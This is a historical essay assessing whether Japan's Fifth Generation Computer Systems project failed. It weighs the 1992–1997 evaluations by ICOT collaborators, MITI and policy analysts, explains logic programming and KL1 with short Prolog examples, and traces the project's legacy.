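# Did Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project Fail? The Retrospective Assessments

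## The project, its promises and the people who judged it

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project was a Japanese national research programme that ran from 1982 to 1993, with a smaller follow-on until March 1995. It aimed to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence, with many processors working side by side and software written in formal logic. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the project and paid for the research. Together with the country's computer makers, it set up a Tokyo laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), to do the work.

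By the end of the project, ICOT had working parallel machines, an operating system for them and many hundreds of published papers, but no commercial product. Writers often cite the project as a failure, while most of the researchers who evaluated it called it a success. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but more of it comes from how each judge defined failure and from who the judges were.

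### Why MITI wanted it

Earlier government projects had helped Japanese computer makers more or less catch up with foreign ones by the end of the 1970s, and officials were discussing what national projects should be for. Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of ICOT's research centre, later wrote in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) that the purpose had changed, and the state would now take risks on new technology and contribute to science worldwide. JIPDEC, the Japan Information Processing Development Center, was a non-profit body backed by government and industry. It ran the committee that planned the project between 1979 and 1981.

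In JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), the planners expected the computers of the 1990s to raise productivity in farming, fishing and offices, save energy and help Japan cope with an ageing population. People would talk to these machines in everyday language, and the machines would approach human intelligence. The research plan had 26 themes, including machine translation, speech understanding and image understanding, and the planners meant to finish prototypes by 1990. They thought leadership in computing would give Japan "bargaining power", help it meet international competition and let it fulfil a rich country's duty to the rest of the world.

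### Logic programming and the speed target

Most computer programs are sequences of instructions. In logic programming the programmer writes down statements that are true, and the computer answers questions by drawing inferences from them. Here is a complete program in Prolog, the best-known language of this kind:

```
parent(taro, hanako).
parent(hanako, ken).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
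```

The first two lines state that Taro is a parent of Hanako and that Hanako is a parent of Ken. The last line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. When asked for Taro's grandchild, Prolog runs a search that the programmer doesn't have to spell out. It matches the question to the rule, looks for a child of Taro, finds Hanako, looks for a child of Hanako and answers Ken. If the program listed a child of Taro with no children before Hanako, Prolog would try that child first, find no grandchild, then go back and try Hanako.

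Each successful match is one logical inference, so this answer takes three. ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS.

In *Aim of the Project*, ICOT treated inference over stored knowledge as the central function of future computers and chose logic programming as the language for the whole system. Prolog was limited for this purpose because it has no built-in way to run processes in parallel. ICOT later designed KL1, a related language that has one.

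The formal goal was much narrower than the hopes of 1981. The planning committee proposed a set of hardware and software technologies and a prototype with about a thousand processors, running at between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). Even the low end of that range was nearly 3,000 times the speed of ICOT's first logic workstation, which ran at about 35,000 LIPS and was meant to match the fastest Prolog system at the time.

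### Timetable and cost

Kahaner (1993), writing from the Tokyo branch of the US Office of Naval Research, relayed the official timetable to Western readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The plan allotted three years to basic technology, four to subsystems and three to the complete prototype. Partway through the last stage the organisers added a year for evaluation and improvement, so the ten-year project took eleven and closed at the end of March 1993. A two-year follow-on project was mainly for moving ICOT's software from special machines, which hardly anyone outside the project owned, to ordinary Unix computers. Authors who give 1992 as the end are counting either the original ten years or the Japanese fiscal year 1992, which ran to March 1993.

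Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The three stage totals in JIPDEC's budget table add up to a similar 54.2 billion yen, although the table gives the overall total as 54.6 billion. Some sources give a figure of just under 57 billion yen, which covers spending up to 1994 and so presumably includes the follow-on project. That would account for the extra 3 billion or so.

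The dollar figures differ far more because the yen rose steeply during the project and the sources converted it at different rates. JIPDEC converted each year's budget at a rate for its period, from 215 yen to the dollar at the start to 140 at the end, and its yearly figures add up to about $327 million. Ishikawa gives $416.54 million for nearly the same sum in yen, which implies a single rate of 130. The 5.1 billion yen of 1984 comes to $23.7 million by JIPDEC's method and about $39 million by Ishikawa's. The $400 million that the news outlet Tech Monitor reported at the end of the project also fits a late rate. JIPDEC's method is closer to what the money was worth in dollars when MITI spent it.

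### Who did the judging

The main assessments, in order of date, are these:

- June 1992: overseas researchers gave their verdicts at a workshop that ICOT organised, and wrote them up afterwards. Uchida and Fuchi, in their *Preface* to the collected reports, explain that they turned to researchers who had collaborated with the project. One contributor put the verdict in the title: Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*.
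- June 1992 and March 1993: MITI's committee for the development of basic computer technology issued an interim report and then the official final one, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993). The ministry was in effect assessing its own project. The committee's chair at the time of the workshop, Hidehiko Tanaka of the University of Tokyo, had also sat on one of the subcommittees that planned the project in 1980.
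- March 1993: nine researchers published a set of personal retrospectives in a leading computing journal, Shapiro, Warren and colleagues (1993), in *The Fifth Generation Project*. Four of the nine had worked at ICOT, and another four had been overseas guests at its workshop.
- 1995 and 1996: two Japanese policy analysts published a case study, first through MITI's own research institute as Nakamura and Shibuya (1995), in *Japan's technology policy*, and then as a journal article (1996). They concluded that the project had fulfilled its primary objective, basic research for the international community, and that industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". That is hard to square with what JIPDEC wrote in 1981 about competition and bargaining power.
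- 1997: the same two analysts joined the economist Hiroyuki Odagiri in a more guarded study of the project as a research consortium, Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*.

### The workshop of 3 June 1992

The workshop took place in a Tokyo hotel from 4 to 9:30 p.m., during the project's last big conference. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the director of ICOT's research centre, chaired it, with two ICOT managers as vice-chairs. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists 21 participants from overseas. Ten of them each had ten minutes to evaluate the project and five for questions. In the evening session, a MITI official presented the plan to give the software away.

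ICOT said openly that it had invited scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, both to get their evaluations and to thank them. It kept the meeting closed so that people could speak freely. The Japanese participants included managers from the computer companies, three MITI officials, and members of the ministry's evaluation working group, who would include the comments in the final report. The agenda also covered ICOT's future after March 1993, so the speakers were reviewing their host's work in front of the people who would decide whether to keep funding it.

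Ehud Shapiro of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, one of the ten speakers, wrote that the talks looked like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" by the "Logic Programming Mafia" against the MITI officials, of whom he counted two (Shapiro 1992). Its members praised the project one after another and urged the ministry to extend ICOT's life. But as far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the talks, and since they were still remarkably alike, he wrote that "perhaps the opinions expressed were sensible after all".

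That may be true, but ICOT had picked the speakers from among its collaborators, who would probably have agreed with one another even if the project had gone only fairly well. Shapiro and another speaker, Keith Clark of Imperial College, had each helped to design a language that ICOT studied while developing its own. Shapiro also proposed in his report that ICOT fund outside research groups, perhaps 50 at 10 million yen a year each.

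Because these judges were so close to the project, their concessions are better evidence than their praise. According to Shapiro, most speakers thought the hardware less important in the long run than the software, and some thought it a mistake to have invested so much in hardware. All seemed to agree that the software had less impact because it ran only on ICOT's own machines. Shapiro thought the project had reached its technological goals and had shown that logic programming was practical, but had not shown that it was better than the alternatives. Another guest, the American computer scientist Evan Tick, had spent a year at ICOT on a US government grant. Tick (1992) observed in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers considered the project's vision a great success and its lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure.

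### Bibel's four ways of judging

Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, also spoke at the workshop. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, which he dated the following day, Bibel (1992) explained what kind of verdict he would give before giving it, a step the other judges mostly skipped.

Bibel distinguished four roles that someone judging the project could take. An accountant counts how many targets in the 1981 plan were met. A journalist compares the results with what the public had come to expect. An economist looks for economic impact. A scientist, the role Bibel chose, estimates the project's net effect by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

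Whether the fastest of ICOT's Parallel Inference Machines succeeded depends on the standard used. It ran at more than 150 million LIPS, above its minimum target of 100 million. But it fell short of the forecast in Tech Monitor, which before the final stage had told readers to expect a machine 500 times as fast as the top mainframes and able to interpret human speech. The MITI committee put the actual machine at about 100 times the inference speed of a large general-purpose computer, and it did not interpret speech. It also failed commercially, because no company put it into production. Its scientific value cannot be judged yet, because that depends on whether someone else would have built such a machine anyway.

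Bibel thought the accountant's method "rather meaningless" for basic research and declined to apply it, but he said he felt that the project had achieved all its core milestones and had dropped some less central topics for good reasons. That judgment depends heavily on which goals count as core. The MITI committee acknowledged that researchers had switched from speech and images to written language midway through, once they saw how much background knowledge a computer would need to handle speech and images, and that ICOT never built the intelligent interface it had planned. Measured against the 26 themes of 1981, those goals would count as missed. The speed result is also less impressive than the committee made it sound, because 150 million LIPS is above the bottom of the target range but far below its top of a billion.

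Bibel conceded that the project had a poor press in the United States and elsewhere, which he blamed on exaggerated hopes. He wrote that the planners had included a vision of knowledge engineering in their first report for political reasons, and that the public mistook it for the final targets. This explanation somewhat understates the planners' responsibility. JIPDEC's own list of research themes included speech understanding and machine translation, so readers had reason to expect them.

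He told the economist more bluntly that, judged by economic results, the project would be "a total failure", because its impact in 1992 was "probably close to zero". Because he was a friend of the project, this is strong evidence that it had little economic impact by then. He thought it was too early to judge the project this way, since basic research takes many years to produce economic results, and he predicted that the impact would probably be enormous in the long run.

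Bibel judged the project "an outstanding success" by the test he preferred. He cited its scientific results, above all the demonstration that a single logical language could serve for both the machines and their software. He also cited the hundreds of young Japanese researchers who had learned the state of the art through ICOT, the new respect abroad for Japanese computer science, and the research programmes that Europe and the United States set up in response.

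Net effect is worth knowing, but it is the hardest of the four to check, because nobody can observe the 1980s without the project. Bibel took the foreign programmes to be a direct consequence of the Japanese one. He did not try to work out what would have happened otherwise, or what the same 54 billion yen and the same engineers might have produced elsewhere. His verdict is an informed estimate by someone who knew the work well.

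Bibel was candid about his ties to the project. He had known Fuchi since 1979 and shared his vision of computing based on logic. He had given an invited lecture at the project's opening conference in 1981 and had received at least ten ICOT researchers at his laboratories in Germany. During a two-week visit in 1990, he encouraged the planners of the final stage to emphasise automated theorem proving, his own field, and two years later he cited ICOT's theorem prover as evidence of the project's success. Bibel admitted that readers might regard his judgement as biased, and asked what was wrong with sharing similar visions in science.

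## Technical results, disputed design choices and what lasted

The project's most concrete technical result is the speed of its Parallel Inference Machines (PIMs). David H. D. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, recalled that the fastest Prolog systems ran at 40,000 logical inferences per second when MITI announced the project. By June 1992 ICOT had passed 100 million, 2,500 times as fast. Warren, a Prolog specialist at the University of Bristol who took part in ICOT's workshop, called this "quite remarkable" because large parallel machines hardly existed when the project began. However, this speed was only the bottom of the planned range, and the top was 25,000 times the original speed.

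The two figures also measure slightly different things. Warren noted that an inference in KL1, the language of the PIMs, is "not quite as powerful" as one in Prolog. He did not quantify the difference, but still put the gain at more than a thousandfold.

A bigger problem is that a comparison with the early 1980s credits the project with progress that would have happened anyway, since ordinary computers had also become much faster. According to Warren, the best general-purpose processors of 1992 already equalled or beat ICOT's earlier logic workstations, the PSI machines. Clark (1992) reported in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that new Prolog compilers gave comparable performance on $5,000 workstations.

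Bibel was more impressed by how well ICOT's programs used extra processors. In a number of cases the speed-up was nearly linear, so 100 processors would do the work almost 100 times as fast as one. That is hard to achieve, but it compares a KL1 program only with itself on a single processor. If an equivalent program in a conventional language ran 20 times as fast on one processor, the KL1 program on 100 processors would be at most five times as fast as the conventional one. Warren asked ICOT for the missing comparison between its applications and ones that took similar effort to write by other methods.

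### Why ICOT left Prolog

KL1 grew out of Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), which Kazunori Ueda designed in 1984. Ueda then spent seven years at ICOT on loan from the electronics company NEC, according to the university profile *Kazunori UEDA*. GHC and KL1 are concurrent logic languages, meant for programs in which many processes run at once and exchange data. They differ from Prolog in how they choose between rules.

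Suppose there are one-way roads from a to b, from a to c and from c to d, and we want to know if there is a route from a to d. In Prolog:

```
edge(a, b).
edge(a, c).
edge(c, d).
path(X, X).
path(X, Z) :- edge(X, Y), path(Y, Z).
```

Prolog tries the road to b first. No road leads out of b, so it backs up to a, tries c, and from there finds d. In GHC, the roads would look like this:

```
edge(a, Y) :- true | Y = b.
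edge(a, Y) :- true | Y = c.
edge(c, Y) :- true | Y = d.
```

The part before the vertical bar is the guard, a test that must succeed before the program can use the rule. Once a guard succeeds, the program commits to that rule and discards the alternatives. Here the guard is `true` for both roads out of a, so the program may commit to b. If it does, it finds no way onward and fails, even though there is a route through c.

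A programmer can get around this by writing a program that lists both b and c, starts a search from each and collects the answers. This suits a parallel machine quite well, but the programmer has to write out a search that Prolog does automatically.

Commitment makes sense when processes affect one another. A process that has sent a page to the printer can't back up and undo it. ICOT wanted to write the PIMs' operating system in its own logic language, and an operating system is full of processes like this. According to *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018), a paper on the project's "hard-won lessons", the aims for KL1 followed from this requirement, because the machine needed a language that could express many kinds of parallel algorithm and describe a full operating system.

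Clark acknowledged his part in the decision. He and Steve Gregory had designed an early concurrent logic language in 1981, borrowing guards and commitment from Tony Hoare's work on communicating processes. Both visited ICOT in 1983, at the same time as Shapiro, who had designed Concurrent Prolog. Clark believed the three of them helped convince Koichi Furukawa and his colleagues, although Furukawa had been considering a concurrent language since before the project started.

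The operating system, PIMOS, is the best evidence that the choice worked technically. Bibel reported that it had about 133,000 lines, all in KL1, on top of a small kernel built into the language system. PIMOS showed that a language derived from logic could be used to write software that keeps track of a changing state, as an operating system must. Many computer scientists had thought logic unsuitable for this. Warren compared the feat to climbing Everest or landing on the Moon, and added that it might not bring "immediate economic benefit".

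Bibel went further and took the amount of software ICOT had written in about two and a half years as proof that logic raises programmers' productivity "by orders of magnitude". That doesn't follow, because nobody had timed comparable programmers writing the same applications in another language. Clark believed ICOT's claims about fast development, but told his hosts that people outside Japan would regard them as unproven. He wanted outsiders who had not helped develop the technology and had no ICOT contract to be able to repeat the experiments, which would require step-by-step documentation in clear English.

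### Warren's objections and the replies

Warren thought the project "a considerable success", yet he spent much of his report on decisions he would have made differently. The most important was ICOT's decision to have programmers specify what should run in parallel. He thought this was worth the effort only for very heavy computations. But he argued that anyone with such a computation should first make the ordinary, sequential program as fast as possible, probably in a low-level language, which leaves little reason to use logic programming.

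Warren would have preferred a system that found the parallelism by itself. In the road example, one processor could explore b while another explored c, with no change to the Prolog program. He had a stake in this, since his own group was building such systems.

Clark replied that when ICOT chose its language, no other kind of logic language that might run efficiently on many processors could also express the processes of an operating system. Bibel likewise called KL1 the best compromise available when ICOT designed it. By 1992, however, Clark was inclined to agree with Warren that newer languages, such as the Prolog extension Andorra, would make a better starting point. Warren's version, Andorra-I, combined Prolog's built-in search with the core of GHC.

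Later work supports Warren's view that automatic parallelism was possible. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, describes two systems, Aurora and MUSE, that explored alternative paths at the same time, and a third, &-Prolog, that ran separate steps within one path in parallel. All three accepted full Prolog and did not require programmers to divide up their programs. But they matured in the late 1980s and early 1990s, well after ICOT had to choose. The history reports real speed-ups for &-Prolog on machines whose processors shared memory, an easier setting than the machine of about a thousand processors that ICOT had planned.

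So ICOT's original choice looks reasonable, and the better criticism is that ICOT didn't reconsider it. Warren blamed the project's fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables, which suited industrial development but seemed to him to have ruled out the changes of direction that basic research needs.

Warren also thought KL1 was too low-level for most users, who had to describe processes and messages when they would rather describe the problem. ICOT built higher-level languages on top of KL1, but Warren expected them to run much faster on a simpler base. Clark saw the layering as a strength because it let ICOT offer more declarative languages without giving up the operating system. Bibel added that whenever ICOT made KL1 faster, everything built on it benefited, including PIMOS and the database system Kappa-P. These replies show that the design was workable, but not whether a simpler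 base would have been faster. Settling that would take a test against versions built on a lower-level language.

Warren's doubt that KL1 was really logic programming is more damaging to the project's larger claims. In his view, a Prolog program can describe a problem, but a KL1 program at best describes an algorithm for solving it, and in practice KL1's users thought only about what the processes would do. He found it "arguable" whether this was logic programming in the original sense. Bibel, who had praised ICOT for running everything on a single logical language, conceded that KL1 was not logical "in pure form". PIMOS is therefore strong evidence that concurrent programming with logical variables and rules works, but much weaker evidence that people can program by stating what is true.

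Warren argued that commercial machines improve so quickly that they soon overtake any special-purpose hardware. He thought it "very possible" that commercial multiprocessors running ICOT's software could come close to the PIMs. He also questioned the decision to aim KL1 at processors with separate memories, which forces the software to keep related data close together and spread the work evenly. Clark largely agreed. He recalled that special machines for the AI language Lisp had failed because good compilers made Lisp nearly as fast on ordinary computers, and he asked ICOT whether it had needed to build five different PIMs. He expected the software to be the project's lasting legacy.

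Bibel disagreed, though with less certainty than he showed elsewhere. He granted that general-purpose machines might improve enough during a special-purpose machine's construction to cancel its advantage. But he was convinced that machines dedicated to a style of programming would eventually become crucial, above all for logic programming. ICOT soon moved in Warren and Clark's direction. It produced KLIC for the follow-on project's switch to Unix machines. KLIC translates KL1 into the common language C, according to *Chapter 23* of KubeDojo's online book.

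### Hewitt's case against logic

Warren, Clark and Bibel all wanted more logic programming, but Carl Hewitt did not. He had helped to develop the Actor model, a rival account of computation in which independent objects send one another messages. In *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs* (2009, later revised), Hewitt argued that ICOT's reliance on Prolog-style rules was a principal cause of its commercial failure. He argued that such rules made large programs hard to organise and ran more slowly than direct message passing. Object-oriented languages such as Java, which had better compilers and libraries, became mainstream instead.

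The point about organisation fits Warren's complaint that KL1 demanded too much of its users. The point about speed is harder to assess, because Hewitt's account of ICOT gives no timings. Hewitt also says that parallel machines of any kind struggled to compete because single processors were getting faster so quickly and connections between processors were so slow. That would have hurt the PIMs whatever language they ran, so we can't judge from the commercial outcome how much the language mattered.

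Hewitt also objected on theoretical grounds to the view of Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, that computation could be "subsumed by deduction". In the 1993 retrospective by Shapiro and colleagues, as Hewitt quotes it, Kowalski recalled being "delighted" that the project had put logic programming at its centre. Hewitt argued that deduction cannot determine what happens when messages arrive in an unpredictable order. Suppose one process sends 1 and then 2 to a printer while another sends the letter a. The printer may receive 1, 2, a, or 1, a, 2, or a, 1, 2, and the program does not determine which.

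This is correct, but it damages concurrent logic programming less than Hewitt suggests. *GLP* (Shapiro 2026), which presents a new language of this family, proves that the outcome of any proper run is a logical consequence of the program. Shapiro also acknowledges that merging two streams can give different results depending on when the data arrive. Each of the three printouts is a valid merge of the messages. Logic guarantees that the result is one of them, and timing determines which. Kowalski's claim is too strong if it means that logic determines everything a computer does, but ICOT didn't need that claim to build a working system.

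The paper calls ICOT "an important research project" and says its architects were right to put so much emphasis on concurrency and parallelism. These concessions carry some weight because Hewitt was a critic with a competing theory.

### Where the ideas went

Concurrent logic programming went out of fashion after the project ended, as Shapiro puts it. Its most prominent commercial use was Virtual Places, a chat product written in Flat Concurrent Prolog, a simplified version of Shapiro's language. AOL bought the product in 1995, and the code was then ported to C. Virtual Places used neither KL1 nor a PIM, so it was a success for ICOT's research field more than for ICOT.

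Shapiro sees the main ideas surviving in Erlang, a language for systems with many small processes that share no memory and communicate by messages. He calls it "perhaps the closest descendant" of concurrent logic programming. As in KL1, Erlang processes choose what to do by matching the pattern of a message, and a variable can receive a value only once. These similarities don't establish how much Erlang owes to the Japanese project. Shapiro extends the line of descent to Akka and Orleans, which he describes as actor frameworks. Hewitt championed the Actor model against ICOT, so both camps can claim some of the same descendants.

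The project's influence on Prolog is easier to trace, and may be among its most lasting technical effects even though ICOT abandoned the language. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* says that ICOT lost an essential part of Prolog's elegance and usefulness when it moved away from it, and that this arguably reduced the project's impact. It also says that the project accelerated work on parallel Prolog, which other countries then carried out. Two Prolog systems still in use, SICStus and Ciao, came out of that research. SICStus began at the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, which Warren described as a counterpart of ICOT, directly inspired by the project's scientific vision.

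Ueda has continued in the direction of GHC. His *Selected Publications* include many papers on LMNtal, a language in which programs transform networks of linked items. LMNtal can check that a system behaves correctly by exploring up to a billion of its states, and a paper for a January 2026 conference applies it to simplifying quantum circuits. LMNtal can also be interpreted in linear logic, a branch of logic that keeps track of how often each assumption is used. Bibel had said in 1992 that the next step after KL1 would have to take linear logic into account. The research line is still productive, although on a far smaller scale than MITI intended.

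### The two bets in 2026

Haridi and Sundström's *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* lists knowledge processing and highly parallel computers as separate goals. The two have had very different outcomes, though ICOT linked them by designing its parallel machines to speed up logical inference.

Computing did move to parallel hardware, as the project's designers had bet, but later than they expected. Warren thought in 1992 that parallel computers would become the norm "in the near future", but single processors kept improving fast enough to delay this for more than a decade. Phones and laptops now have several processor cores, and companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once.

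Modern AI uses a different kind of parallelism from ICOT's, however. Warren liked ICOT's applications, which included chip design, molecular biology and theorem proving, because they were so unlike the "regular and repetitive numeric computations" typical of parallel computing. Modern AI depends on those repetitive computations, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Bibel was right that specialised machines would become crucial, but today's are specialised for arithmetic rather than logic.

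The project bet that logic would be the basis of AI, and it was wrong. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from enormous numbers of examples, not inference engines applying rules that people wrote down. Learning from examples also turned speech recognition and machine translation, which the planners of 1981 had hoped for, into everyday products.

Logic programming is still useful as a way for AI to write code. With GLP, Shapiro and the AI model Claude first work out what each part of a program should do and what types of data it handles. Claude then writes, tests and corrects the code. In one case, an automatic checker rejected a rule that mixed up sending a value and receiving one, and Claude fixed it using only the error message.

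Shapiro argues that concurrent logic programming failed to spread because average programmers found it inaccessible, and that AI removes this obstacle. Shapiro is one of the field's founders, so his explanation is a significant concession to Warren, who had warned in 1992 about the burden on programmers. His claim about AI has less support so far. Claude has built working GLP programs for social networks and digital currencies, but these are Shapiro's own projects, and he says the evidence that GLP suits such work better than mainstream languages do is preliminary.

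## Whether the lack of products made it a failure

The usual argument that the project failed has two premises: that MITI meant it to make Japan a leader in computing, and that no successful product or widely used application came of it. The second is largely true, and even Bibel put the economic impact in 1992 close to zero. The first is only partly true, and the argument depends on it, because a lack of products counts against a project only if products were part of its purpose.

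### What MITI wanted

Nakamura and Shibuya hold that industrial competitiveness was never the project's goal. They judged the project by three criteria that don't require commercial products: its effect on academic research, its benefits to other countries, and its success with research that companies tend to neglect because their rivals would share the gains.

Earlier accounts contradict them. After visiting ICOT, Shapiro described the project in *The Fifth Generation Project - Trip Report* (1983) as part of Japan's effort to become a leader in the computer industry. He also wrote that it would do original research and share the results, to answer the accusation that Japan exploited foreign knowledge and contributed none of its own. The planners had combined the same two aims in the summary of their plan (JIPDEC, 1982). They wrote that Japan no longer needed to chase more developed countries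 and should aim for "leadership and creativity". They expected the project to help "our computer industry" and to fulfil an international duty.

But the scientific aim that Nakamura and Shibuya describe was there from the start. At the project's opening conference in October 1981, a MITI director named Okamatsu said that the government would support only basic research and development. He called the project a complete departure from the old policy of copying technologies that other countries had already announced. MITI did expect commercial use eventually. It was willing to pay for the research because the work was risky, would take a long time to reach the market and could have very large effects if it succeeded.

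The need to pay for that later step was also clear in 1981. Toda, a research manager at the telephone company NTT, told the same session that commercialising basic research takes more than ten times as much effort as the research itself. If cost is roughly proportional to effort, commercialising the project's research would have cost more than 500 billion yen, on top of the 54 billion that MITI eventually spent.

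The aim was therefore mixed from the start, and the emphasis changed later. In his 1992 report, Shapiro quoted two goals from his own account of ten years earlier: an integrated system suitable for the major applications of the next decade, and more prestige for Japan. He declared both "fully achieved". But he admitted that he and other supporters had hoped to see commercial applications "well on their way" by then, and that this had not happened. The claim that products were "never the goal" is wrong, and so is the claim that MITI had promised them within ten years.

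### Where Gallaire looked for actual use

Hervé Gallaire had been the first director of ECRC, a research laboratory owned by the European computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens, and he acknowledged that it had much in common with ICOT. In *Report on FGCS Project*, dated the day before the 1992 workshop, he called the scientific success beyond dispute. He had never believed that ICOT could carry out much of its "grand plan", but he had expected "actual use" of some of the technology by the end of the project.

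He first looked for real applications, programs that did a job for users outside the laboratory. He found few, but respected the effort behind the demonstrations.

He also saw no direct benefit to the computer manufacturers yet, which disappointed him because they had lent the project staff and worked for it as subcontractors. He could not tell from a distance whether ICOT had done enough to win their real support, which may have been hard to get after TRON and SIGMA, two other Japanese computing projects of the 1980s. But he expected the companies to draw on ICOT's skills once they wanted to build parallel systems. Treleaven thought they had already received the most valuable part of the project, its plan, in which Japan's leading experts had gathered the best information in the world and agreed on where computing was going. However, none of the companies put the fastest inference machine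 into production.

Finally, Gallaire considered the project's influence on the rest of computer science. He saw little so far, but some promising signs in legal reasoning and theorem proving. Some of this work contained new ideas, such as CAL, a language for solving equations within a logic program. More of it used known methods that became practical when run on a powerful parallel machine. That is useful, but it is a weaker argument for ICOT's approach, because any other machine of similar power might have done the same.

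### Applications without users

Shapiro attributed the shortage of convincing applications partly to ICOT finishing its hardware and software late, which left little time to write any. He thought the main reason the applications had not proved the approach superior was that ICOT had developed them in "an artificial setup", when they should have come from people who needed them, in the place where they needed them.

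Gallaire proposed a payroll package, the kind of product the project lacked. Rules and a knowledge base would make it easy to adapt to each employer, many processors could work through the records at once, and constraint solving could assign people to tasks. Companies already had payroll software, so ICOT could have compared its package with theirs on development time, maintenance, speed and running costs, which isn't possible with a demonstration that nobody depends on.

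Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, was also unimpressed by the applications. Alain Michard managed international relations at INRIA, the French computing research institute. He had not dealt directly with ICOT's researchers before, so he was more independent than most of the guests, but logic programming was not his field. He thought people had built similar applications on ordinary computers, and that ICOT's did not clearly show what its integrated system added.

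The planners heard this criticism before the project began. At the 1981 conference, the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions said that they did not seem to have consulted users enough. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the planning committee, acknowledged in his closing remarks that neglect of applications seemed to be the main criticism, but said the project lacked the resources to broaden its scope. In 1992, Shapiro proposed 50 research grants for outside groups with their own applications. These would have cost 500 million yen a year, about a tenth of the project's average annual spending, so the project could probably have afforded to involve users earlier.

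### Machines that nobody else had

Outsiders could not easily try the software. Takashi Chikayama, one of ICOT's software researchers, listed the obstacles in *Parallel Basic Software* (1994). The PIMs had many experimental features, and ICOT had not yet given much thought to the machines' cost, so few people could get one. KL1 was the only high-level language on them, so users could not run their existing programs. The operating system was also unfamiliar, and newcomers had to learn it before they got any benefit.

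The special hardware may not have been worth this isolation. Chikayama's team later ran the single-processor core of KLIC, the version of KL1 for ordinary computers, on one of the PIMs. On average it was about as fast as the original KL1 system, although it made no use of the machine's special features. The result surprised the team, even though the comparison somewhat favored KLIC because the original system carried extra machinery for parallel work.

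ICOT began giving its software away over the internet in August 1992, but users still needed one of ICOT's own machines to run it. A version of KL1 already ran on Unix computers, but as Furukawa explained in the summary that Kahaner relayed, it was suitable only for learning the language. Gallaire had noticed the same problem, and added that it seemed difficult to take only parts of the software.

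KLIC was meant to solve this problem, and it largely did for new programs. Programmers could combine it with C code, and it was about twice as fast as the Prolog system SICStus on a standard set of test programs, partly because KL1 leaves out Prolog's built-in search.

The programs ICOT had already written were harder to port to KLIC. Almost all of them relied on PIMOS, whose system calls KLIC did not support. ICOT's *NOTICES FOR IFS KL1 PROGRAM EXECUTION ON KLIC* warned users that porting the large programs would be "fairly difficult" and that sometimes only part of a program would run. Chikayama's team ported two of the most important, the database system Kappa and the theorem prover MGTP, but had to rewrite the low-level parts of Kappa in C.

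### How many people took the free software

By the end of June 1998, ICOT had counted 46,760 accesses to its free software. About 18,995 of these, or 41 per cent, were to the programs themselves, though ICOT described the share as half. The rest were to documents such as "Read-me" files. Program accesses averaged fewer than 270 a month over almost six years. ICOT also reported that accesses were rising quickly after a new release of KLIC, which supports the view that the special machines had limited the software's use.

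These figures are a better measure of curiosity than of use, since one person could fetch many files and the figures don't show how many people ran a program or built anything with it. In 1992 Michard had proposed a more demanding test. He thought the most powerful way to convince the computing world that the project had succeeded would be a large community of users developing original applications. He gave the software a reasonable chance of repeating the success of Unix within five to ten years if MITI paid for a strong team to maintain it. MITI paid for two more years, but the software did not spread anywhere near as widely as Unix.

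The software outlived the project, although Shapiro had predicted that without ICOT it would "simply die". In fiscal 1995, AITEC, a Japanese institute that commissioned research, supported further work on KLIC by Chikayama, who had moved to the University of Tokyo. Ueda released a maintenance version that runs on Linux and Mac computers (*KL1 to C compiler system*, 2018). Both men had helped create the technology at ICOT, so their work is evidence of its makers' continued commitment rather than of wider adoption.

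Nakamura and Shibuya went further, claiming that the project had ended its research's dependence on government money, whereas most such projects decline. They could hardly have known this yet, because funding ended in March 1995 and the first version of their study came out the same year. Ueda's release is better evidence for their claim than anything they could have had at the time, but it concerns only one piece of software.

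### The expectations and the headlines

Much of the public's disappointment goes back to *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum led one of the main American groups building expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to fields such as medicine. The book predicted that such systems would dominate computing by the 1990s and warned that the United States would be in deep trouble without a systematic effort to compete. Its tone was warlike, and a magazine piece with the same title (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) began with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and the value of knowledge in winning wars.

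John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was more sceptical at the time. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he complained of "apocalyptic language" that implied only one country's computer industry could survive, and observed that Western scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their own governments. He had little doubt that ICOT would build parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering, but he doubted that it could move computing towards the intelligent use of knowledge in ten years, because the applications were "ill-defined" and some goals needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, his own field, he was told "no-one".

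McCarthy's forecast, made nine years before the verdicts of 1992, was close to what happened, which is good evidence that the gap between the machines and their uses was foreseeable. The Japanese side had encouraged the high hopes too. Moto-oka told the 1981 conference, admitting to a little exaggeration, that the project aimed to be "the space shuttle of the knowledge world".

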